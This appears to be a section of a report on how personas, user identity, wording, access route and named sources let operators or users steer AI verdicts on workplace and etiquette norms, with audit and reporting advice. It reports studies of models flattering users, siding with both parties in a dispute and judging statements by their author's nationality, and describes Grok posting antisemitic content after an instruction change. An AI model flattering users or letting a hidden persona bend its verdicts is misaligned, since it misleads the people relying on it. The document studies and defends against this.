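Suppose the company wants the verdict "acceptable" in 100 cases. It can get that verdict in 45 of them by choosing among 20 personas, but it can already get it in 25 by choosing among 20 rewordings of the question. The auditor should repeat the test with "unacceptable" as the wanted verdict, because personas that make the model more lenient may not help someone who wants it to be stricter.

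Someone who can try many personas can have a good chance of getting the verdict they want, even if each persona has only a small effect. If each of 20 personas has an 8% chance of flipping the verdict to the wanted side, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Real personas won't be independent, and some cases flip more easily than others, so the chance could be very different even if the average flip rate is still 8%.

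| How the 20 personas behave | Cases with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| All flip independently, with the same probability in every case | 81% |
| They form four groups of five, and each group flips together | 28% |
| All 20 flip together | 8% |
| They flip independently, with probability 0.01 in four-fifths of cases and 0.36 in the rest | 35% |

Trying several personas is less likely to flip the verdict when they tend to flip it in the same cases. If a sales manager and a factory foreman excuse the shouting in exactly the same cases, trying both is no better than trying one.

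In the last row, the chance of finding at least one flip is 18% for clear cases but over 99.9% for borderline ones. The overall figure is lower than 81% because most of the flips fall in a small number of cases. In a borderline case, however, the company can almost certainly get the verdict it wants. An auditor should therefore report clear and borderline cases separately.

Someone may be able to steer a verdict with only a few minutes of trial and error, and their chance of success also depends on how many personas they try. If 2 of the 20 personas on the list give the wanted verdict, someone who tries 5 at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, because the probability of missing both is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.55.

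Someone who can try 20 rewordings may not need a persona to steer the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits to their stories changed 7% to 8% of the verdicts, although some of those changes were random variation between repeated runs and not all were in the same direction.

Choosing among personas can change a rating by much more than the typical difference between them. If personas' ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With the spread that Costa and colleagues found across characters (0.66 to 1.04 points), picking the most favourable of 20 would raise an answer by about 1.2 to 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This is only a rough guide to verdicts, because those characters answered a general questionnaire and many would be hard to defend as judges of a particular case.

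### "You are" and "I am"

An operator would usually steer a model with "You are a chief financial officer", and a user with "I am a chief financial officer". *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, June 2026), a study of environmental attitudes, tests both phrasings with the same identities. It gives models 17 questions from a German survey. Seven measure feelings about the environment, such as concern about the conditions left to future generations, and ten measure thoughts about it, such as views on the sustainable use of resources. Each set is scored from 0 to 10, so a model's two scores can be plotted as a point on a plane.

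The researchers then tested three models with each of six professional roles, including a scientist, a start-up founder and an economically liberal politician. They measured how far each role moved the point from the model's default and averaged the six distances.

| Model | Average movement with "You are…" | Average movement with "I am…" | Distance between the centres of the two sets of answers |
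|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |

Assigning the role to the model affected Grok and GPT-5.2 more than assigning it to the user did, but the reverse was true for Claude. An auditor who tests only persona prompts would therefore miss the larger effect in Claude. Most changes went in the expected direction. For example, the economic liberal role lowered both scores, and the role of an environmental organisation's employee raised both.

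The distance in the last column compares the average verdict across all roles under each wording, so opposite movements cancel out. Kunkel and colleagues take a small distance to mean that it makes no difference to a model's verdicts whether the role belongs to the model or to the user, but the averages can match even when the wordings have different effects. Suppose "You are" raises the verdict by 1.3 points for one role and lowers it by 1.3 for another, while "I am" raises and lowers it by only 0.7. The two averages are identical, although "You are" has almost twice the effect. Something like this must have happened in GPT-5.2, whose averages were only 0.10 apart even though the roles moved its verdicts by 1.28 points with one wording and 0.74 with the other.

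It is also unclear how the models interpreted "I am". Kunkel and colleagues count movement after "I am a chief financial officer" as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user. But they use the same first-person form, with opinions such as "I find the fear many people have of climate change exaggerated", to test how accurately a model can reproduce the attitudes of groups in the German population, and there they count movement towards the user's group as success. A model may reasonably treat a survey question after "I am…" as a request to fill in the survey on the user's behalf.

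The study measures attitudes rather than verdicts on behaviour, and it uses only one wording for each role, so it doesn't show that Claude would judge shouting more leniently for a user who manages a sales team. Kunkel and colleagues note that personal details can also reach a model through saved instructions or its memory of earlier conversations. The test with 20 personas should therefore include a second round that presents the same identities as details about the user.

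### Being a party to the dispute

Users often ask about their own quarrels, and a model may side with them whichever side they are on. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ELEPHANT* by presenting models with both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged each version separately and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong.

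On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. The researchers added no nationality, religion or job to the prompts, so the result is about which side of the quarrel the user was on, not who the user was.

A model might clear both sides for reasons other than flattery. The test left out the forum's "no one is in the wrong" option, so a model that judged both sides' behaviour reasonable would have to clear both. Retelling the story from the other side can also change how the behaviour looks. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) quotes a pair of accounts in which a 15-year-old complains that their mother went to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" out with her coworkers.

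Rewriting the stories in the third person made little difference. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts instead of 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 68% instead of 67%. Much of the effect may therefore come from how each side tells the story rather than from the word "I", although a model could still guess which character was the user. Someone who wants a favourable verdict may do as well by giving a sympathetic account as by choosing the right identity.

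The same paper includes a version of the test closer to etiquette, using 858 NormAd scenarios in which someone breaks a cultural norm. One prompt is written from the point of view of the person who broke the norm and the other from that of someone who was offended, and both end with a question such as "Am I right here?" On average, the models answered "yes" to both sides in 34% of cases, ranging from 10% for Claude to 74% for Mistral 7B. DeepSeek V3 sided with both people in 65% of the Reddit conflicts but only 11% of these cases, while Gemini's rate rose from 15% to 49%. A model's results on the Reddit conflicts are therefore a poor predictor of its results on etiquette. Answering "yes" to both sides can also be fair, since a foreign guest may reasonably not know a rule and the host may reasonably mind that it was broken.

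Two smaller sources suggest that the effect depends on the model and the kind of pressure. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a course project that audits the benchmark, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that strongly positive inducements had little effect on moral ratings or moved them away from the user's view.

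To separate the effect of a user's identity from that of their side in a dispute, an auditor has to vary both. In an invented example, a model rates eating with the left hand on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

| | No identity given | "I'm from India" |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about Sarah | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| The user asks about their own behaviour | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Saying "I'm from India" makes the model stricter, lowering the rating by 0.3, while asking about oneself raises it by 0.7. An auditor who compared only the first cell (2.9) with the last (3.3) would wrongly conclude that Indian users get more lenient verdicts.

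### The chat app and the developer interface

The answer can also depend on how the user reaches the model. Companies offer their models in consumer chat apps and through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers send prompts directly. Most researchers use the API. Klem and Peters gave four newer models 1,000 pairs of opposing stories from the benchmark, through both the chat apps and the API.

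ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through the API. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides more often through the API (82.3% of pairs) than in its app (43.0%). The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, also differed significantly between app and API.

Random variation doesn't explain these gaps. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times in each app, and the three results agreed 91.4% of the time. Setting the API's temperature to zero, which was possible for every model except ChatGPT, didn't change the conclusions.

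The companies' system prompts for their apps are one possible cause of the difference between the apps and the APIs, but the experiment couldn't isolate them from the apps' other features. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's greater consistency in its app may reflect the value that Chinese culture places on social harmony. That explanation is weak because a Chinese company built the model behind both the app and the API, so culture can't explain a difference between them unless the app adds something the API lacks. An auditor who wants to know what employees will see should test the finished product, including its system prompt, rather than the bare model.

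### Naming who made the statement

A prompt can also give an identity to a third person rather than to the model or the user. For example, a user might write "A colleague from China says the shouting was fine" and ask whether the model agrees.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*) tested how naming a source affects a model's evaluation of a statement. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, once with no source and once under each of nine attributions, including "a person" and a person from France, China or the United States, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

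When no source was given for the statements, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of writing and rating models. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell most, by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

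Models may be judging whether an opinion suits its author instead of assessing the argument. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China.

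The bias varied. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (by 1.5). All four models are now old, and agreeing with a political statement is different from judging someone's manners. For etiquette, a source's nationality can be relevant evidence, since an Indian colleague probably knows more than a Swedish one about eating with the left hand in India. But someone who wants a claim to look weak could attribute it to a speaker whom the model associates with the opposite view. An auditor can check for this by asking again without the source.

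### What a one-sided verdict does to its reader

Steering a verdict matters only if the verdict influences somebody, and the best evidence that it can comes from experiments on sycophantic advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On 2,000 forum posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

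The study's main result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because it is close to the average of the study's three gaps, which were 48 points on general advice, 51 on the forum's posts and 47 on statements describing harmful acts. On general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a gap of 48 points means that models did so more than twice as often.

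The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a model over eight turns. Half of the models affirmed the participant's actions, at about the same rate as commercial products, and the others didn't. The researchers' position resembled an operator's, because they, rather than the participants, decided in advance whether each model would affirm the participant.

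Participants who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings don't show whether they later apologised.

In another experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to the effects of the affirming advice, but those effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers didn't assign that perception, so other differences between the participants could explain the stronger effects. The pattern is still worrying for norm oracles, because people consult them for a neutral opinion.

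In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A verdict that never discusses the colleague who was shouted at may therefore be a warning sign, even when it sounds balanced.

There is similar evidence for moral principles built into a model. In an experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 274 participants interacted with a deontological model, which put duties and rules first, a utilitarian model, which judged acts by their consequences, or a control. The deontological model strengthened participants' deontological inclinations by 0.77 standard deviations and weakened their utilitarian ones by 0.75. The utilitarian model strengthened utilitarian inclinations by 0.67 but didn't significantly change deontological ones. An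 operator who chooses a model's moral principles can therefore affect how users judge right and wrong, as well as the answers they receive.

### What developers let operators change

Model developers publish rules on what operators may ask of their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets operators give Claude a different name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks and change many of its defaults. Claude should follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, and it may keep the system prompt confidential. Operators can't turn Claude against the interests of the users it serves, and Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

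The veteran sales manager persona would probably seem to follow these rules, since a company could have good reasons to want advice from someone who knows the trade. Using the persona to talk employees out of justified complaints would break the ban on working against users. But the line in the system prompt looks the same in both cases, and Claude can't see that the company rejected ten other personas first.

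The constitution's honesty rules also leave a gap. They apply to Claude's sincere assertions and exempt role-play that the user has set up. An employee who doesn't know about the sales manager persona hasn't set up any role-play and will take "acceptable" as a sincere verdict. On the most natural reading, the exemption therefore doesn't cover a hidden persona, even though the operator is allowed to assign one.

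The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers (its term for operators), and developers' instructions above those from users. Developers can change many defaults within OpenAI's limits. The Model Spec also includes a rule that the model should not change its stance just to agree with the user. This rule addresses steering by users more directly than steering by operators, because operators can openly instruct the model to take a different point of view, and the model is supposed to follow that instruction.

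A case from July 2025 shows that a few lines of instructions can change a deployed model's judgments. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a statement on July 12, xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had been active for 16 hours. The lines xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its values to engage users, and to reinforce views they had already expressed, including hateful ones.

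The operator's instructions changed Grok's judgments without any change to the model, and people who read its posts couldn't tell which instructions had produced them. But this wasn't steering in the sense used here, because xAI described the result as unintended and nobody had chosen the instructions to get a particular verdict. The instructions also set a manner of speaking rather than a nationality, religion or job.

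## Setting up the model and reporting its verdicts

A persona can distort a model's verdict, and someone with a stake in the outcome can choose the persona. Some people will still need a verdict, and they can set up the model in at least five ways, none of which removes every error.

| Set-up | Wrong size or pattern of differences | Flattening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the society, assign no persona | Remains | Remains | Nobody can choose the persona, but someone still chooses the wording and the society |
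| Look up survey answers | Fixed where the survey covers the case | Fixed if the whole split of answers is used | Someone still chooses which survey question fits |
| Describe people's values | Smaller errors in national averages | Reduced | Harder if the profiles are a random sample of real people |
| Train on survey answers | Reduced, least on new questions | Reduced if the training data keep the disagreement | Remains |
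| Ask a declared panel of personas | Remains | Shows a split, which may not be the real one | Visible, but whoever picks the panel can still steer it |

### Naming the society without a persona

The simplest safeguard is to ask "How would people in India rate this?" and leave out the persona. An operator then can't get a lenient verdict by swapping a mediator persona for a sales manager one.

On questions about values, asking a model to predict people's answers is usually at least as accurate as asking it to role-play. Predictions were closer to survey answers in three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. Prediction helps least for countries whose answers are already close to the model's defaults. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction brought it 0.073 closer to people's answers on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.010 closer for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United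 States. Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were further from people's answers than its defaults were. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 86% of the persona questions, so its accuracy score for predictions leaves out about a fifth of the cases.

Leaving out the persona doesn't supply information the model lacks. The models in the 90-society study had no persona, yet they underestimated the differences between societies by more than half.

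### Looking up survey answers

If a survey has already asked people about the behaviour, the model only has to match the case to the right question. For an argument at a party in Brazil, it can take the average rating from the 90-society survey instead of estimating one. The differences between societies then come from people's reported ratings.

Eriksson and colleagues calculate that about a fifth of the variation between societies' survey averages is sampling noise. Each average is based on anywhere from 1 to 217 ratings, so it is worth checking the number of ratings before relying on an average.

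A bigger problem is that the survey leaves out some behaviours. It covered eating in various situations but not eating with the left hand, so it can't settle whether Sarah behaved acceptably. A model that matched her dinner to "eat in a restaurant" would return an accurate rating of the wrong act. Someone with a stake in the verdict could also choose the match that suits them. For example, a manager's outburst could count as "shout in anger" or as "argue", which may have different ratings.

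Giving a model survey results from similar questions is less reliable than looking up the answer itself. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave models the five most similar questions from a large collection, along with people's answers. They measured the distance between the predicted and real splits of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding the examples increased Llama 3 70B's distance from 0.138 to 0.166 on one set of American opinion questions and from 0.160 to 0.182 on another. Mistral 7B improved slightly on the second set. These models are old, and newer ones may make better use of such examples.

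### Describing values instead of demographics

A persona can describe what someone believes instead of where they live or how old they are. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took real respondents from the World Values Survey and turned some of their answers into short descriptions of their values. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers for each country.

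The tests covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4, and ten countries and territories. For most combinations of model and country, the value descriptions predicted national averages better than a country label or demographic details did. The improvement was largest for places that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Giving the model the respondents' raw answers as examples worked much less well than describing their values in words. A fairly small number of personas was enough to achieve most of the improvement.

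The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct this with a second adjustment:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βk*)

Here *pₖ* is the model's original probability for answer *k*, and *qₖ* is the adjusted one. *T* sets how far the answers spread, and *β* is chosen to restore the original average. In this invented example, *T* is 3 and *β* is about 0.37.

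| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original answers | 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% | 10% | 3.96 |
| After raising the temperature | 9% | 12% | 18% | 41% | 20% | 3.50 |
| After restoring the average | 3% | 6% | 14% | 45% | 32% | 3.96 |

The adjustment brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to that of real people's answers. But it leaves the model's average unchanged even when that average is wrong, and choosing *T* requires human answers to other questions.

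A person's values also only weakly predict what they will think about a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. Predictions from the questionnaire about which of two values a person would rank higher were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions of law and justice, but self-direction was far ahead in personal life choices.

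Some of that weakness may arise because a language model translated people's chosen values into the questionnaire's categories. The two findings are compatible because errors about individuals can cancel out in a national average. Value descriptions therefore look more useful for estimating how a country would answer than for predicting what a 25-year-old woman from Mumbai would think of Sarah. Abels and colleagues advise against using simulated answers in place of public consultation or for high-stakes decisions.

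### Training on how people's answers divide

Developers can also train a model on survey results. Suh and colleagues used 3,229 questions from American opinion surveys to train models to predict how each group's answers were split. On questions from surveys outside the training data, the distance between Llama 3 70B's predicted split and the real one fell from 0.138 to 0.094. A uniform guess scored 0.178 and a fresh sample of real people scored 0.031, so training removed about 40% of the model's error in excess of the human sample's.

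Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on country-level survey results in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Their method beat others, even for countries that weren't in the training data, but their best models still struggled, especially with new questions. This matters for a norm oracle because people bring it new cases all the time.

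Part of the benefit may come from making the model less certain. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model and reduced its average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced it to 0.17. Jo also found unpredictable side effects. For example, training on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* made the model worse at creative tasks.

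Training data can make flattening worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six small open models on individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The models' answers became more accurate, meaning closer to people's, but personas from different countries began to answer almost alike. On a measure of how much answers differed between countries, real people scored 37.9, the untrained models 17.5 to 31.2, and the trained models less than 11. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people had chosen "trust somewhat". The accuracy score gave partial credit for near misses, so a model could score well by always choosing an answer near the middle.

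It isn't clear how much of this uniformity was in the models' probabilities. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 60% will still output "acceptable" every time if it always selects the most likely answer. Fine-tuning on human answers restored most of the spread in the digital-twin data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, so training on individual answers doesn't necessarily cause flattening.

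Some developers deliberately remove disagreement from the training data. *DVMap* (2026) leaves out a demographic profile's answers to a question whenever people with that profile disagreed, about 9.2% of the samples. A model trained this way gets no examples of the disputes where users most need to know that people are divided.

These studies all used surveys of opinions and values, so the gains may not carry over to judgments about table manners. A trained model also answers for whichever group the prompt names, so the operator can choose a group whose answers suit them.

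### Declaring a panel

A panel makes the choice of viewpoints public. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics, and anyone who knows this allocation can object to it. The system has learned from real people's past judgments how each of them tends to decide. It repeatedly draws jurors from these people to fill the seats, predicts their decisions and combines the predictions into one verdict.

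A panel of persona prompts is not based on any such record of real judgments. Modular Pluralism, a later method, replaces the individual jurors with several models trained on text from different communities, and another model combines their answers. Jo objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. When Suh and colleagues tried the method on American opinion questions, its distance from people's answers was 0.285, worse than a uniform guess. But this test was harsher than the one its designers had used, which scored the method on predicting the most popular answer.

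Caricatures can produce a realistic split by accident. In this invented example, two groups differ only slightly, but the model makes them complete opposites.

| | Real people who accept the behaviour | Personas that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 100% |
| Group B | 45% | 0% |
| Panel with 5 seats for A and 5 for B | 50% | 50% |
| Panel with 7 seats for A and 3 for B | 52% | 70% |

The evenly divided panel's acceptance rate matches that of real people exactly, even though the panel is wrong about both groups. Moving two seats from B to A changes the panel's rate by 20 points, when the real rate would change by only 2. This exaggeration therefore gives whoever allocates the seats more influence over the result.

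The choice of panel members within a country matters too. Yao and colleagues found that the average difference in values between demographic groups in the same culture (0.306) was almost as large as that between cultures (0.354). Random samples of a community represented it better than samples from a single demographic group, which is a reason to draw panel members at random from a list of real people. Simulated members were also too similar to each other, and usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what those people personally believed. This matters less to a user who wants to know the norm than to one who wants to know how far people privately disagree with it.

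### What to report with a verdict

Someone who relies on a verdict should be able to repeat it and see what it depended on. That requires the following information:

- **Exact prompt:** the system prompt, any persona or panel, and the full question. If the prompt includes a warning against stereotypes, the report should also give the result without it.
- **Model version:** the full version name, date and settings, including whether the model reasons before answering.
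- **Default verdict:** the answer with no persona, user identity or society, alongside the answer actually used.
- **Wording effect:** the range across rewordings, with the number of repeats, refusals and unusable answers.
- **Human benchmark:** who answered, when, how many there were, and whether they gave their own view or what they thought others expected.
- **Spread:** how people's answers divided, and how the model's did.
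- **Choice of persona:** who chose it, when, why, and which others they tried. If there was no persona, the same applies to the wording and the society.

Eriksson and colleagues' work shows why this much detail is useful. They published their prompt word for word, including a missing space before each scenario, and repeated part of the test with the space added. Because of a fault, their software had stored ratings for only 15.6% of the main GPT-5 calls, which made the difference ratio look like 0.58. They had kept every raw reply, so they could correct the ratio to 0.49. They also reported that Gemini reasoned on every call, even at the lowest possible setting, although they had planned to run the later models without reasoning.

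### Choosing the persona before the case

An operator who fixes the persona before seeing a case can't pick the one that gives the verdict they want. In the earlier example with 20 independent personas, committing to one in advance cuts the operator's chance of getting that verdict from 81% to 8%.

This doesn't make the persona accurate or stop a company from choosing a generally lenient persona in advance because it expects most complaints to be about managers. The company could even have tested different personas on last year's complaints before choosing. It should therefore record every persona it tried, have someone without a stake approve the choice, and run the steering test on past cases.

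Researchers are similarly tempted to choose a hypothesis or threshold after seeing the results. When Eriksson and colleagues preregistered their predictions, they also set the rules for deciding whether the predictions held. An operator can commit in advance too, by giving a staff representative a dated copy of its prompt and decision rule.

### A complaint about a manager

In this invented case, a company with offices in India wants a model to help with complaints about behaviour at work. On 1 March, the company and a staff representative agree to ask the model, "What percentage of office workers in India would find this unacceptable?" They decide to word the question five ways and ask each version ten times, without assigning the model a persona. They also commission a survey in which 200 office workers in India judge common kinds of behaviour at work, and agree to use its figures for any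 case it covers.

On 9 March, an employee reports that a manager shouted at a colleague in a meeting about a missed deadline. The survey includes this kind of incident. An auditor also runs the veteran sales manager persona to see what it would have changed.

| | Would find it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Model, no society named | 84% |
| Model, India named, average of five wordings | 70% |
| Lowest and highest of the five wordings | 62% and 78% |
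| Model, India named, sales manager persona | 40% |
| Survey of 200 office workers in India | 58% |

The persona shifts the estimate by 30 points, while the wordings differ by at most 16, so the shift is unlikely to be only a wording effect. The auditor should still run the persona with all five wordings. If the company had followed the majority, adding the persona would have changed the verdict from unacceptable to acceptable.

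Without the persona, the model overestimates disapproval by 12 points, so the company uses the survey's figure of 58%. The survey had 200 respondents, so its margin of error is about 7 points.

In the survey, 46% of the 50 managers found the shouting unacceptable, compared with 62% of the other 150 people. The model estimates 52% and 76%. The gap between the two groups is 24 points in the model's estimates and 16 in the survey, a difference ratio of 1.5. But the margin of error on the survey's gap is about 16 points, so the auditor can't be sure that the model overstates the gap.

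If the model only advises, it can report all of this to the employee: "In a survey of 200 office workers in India, 58% found this unacceptable. Managers were less likely to object than other staff." It can add that the survey didn't mention a missed deadline. The employee can then decide what to do, knowing that people disagree.

An agent that handles the complaint itself has to do something. Suppose it can file a formal complaint, do nothing or pass the case to a personnel officer. The 58% isn't the probability that the manager was wrong, so the agent also needs a rule for turning disagreement into action. On 1 March, the company and the staff representative agreed on these costs, where *s* is the share of people who find the behaviour unacceptable:

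| Action | Cost | Cost when *s* = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| File a formal complaint | 3 × (1 − *s*) | 1.26 |
| Do nothing | *s* | 0.58 |
| Ask the personnel officer | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule treats an unwarranted formal complaint as three times as bad as ignoring a justified one. Asking the officer has the least expected harm, so the agent passes the case on. It would do the same for any share between 20% and about 93%, a range that includes all five wordings and the estimate with the sales manager persona. Here, being able to ask a person protects the decision from steering better than a simple majority rule would. The harm scores are also a moral choice, and a company could rig them, so they need a date and someone else's approval. If the shouting broke a law or a company rule, that should decide the matter whatever the survey found.

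The adviser and the agent can also reach seemingly opposite conclusions from the same figure. If no personnel officer were available, the agent would be better off doing nothing than filing a complaint, even though most people found the shouting unacceptable. The adviser would still tell the employee that most people objected.

Suppose the survey hadn't covered shouting, and the model's five estimates had ranged from 15% to 95%. The adviser should give no verdict and explain that the answer depends on how the question is worded. The agent should also send the complaint to the personnel officer with the five estimates attached, because giving no verdict without passing the case on would have the same effect as deciding to do nothing.
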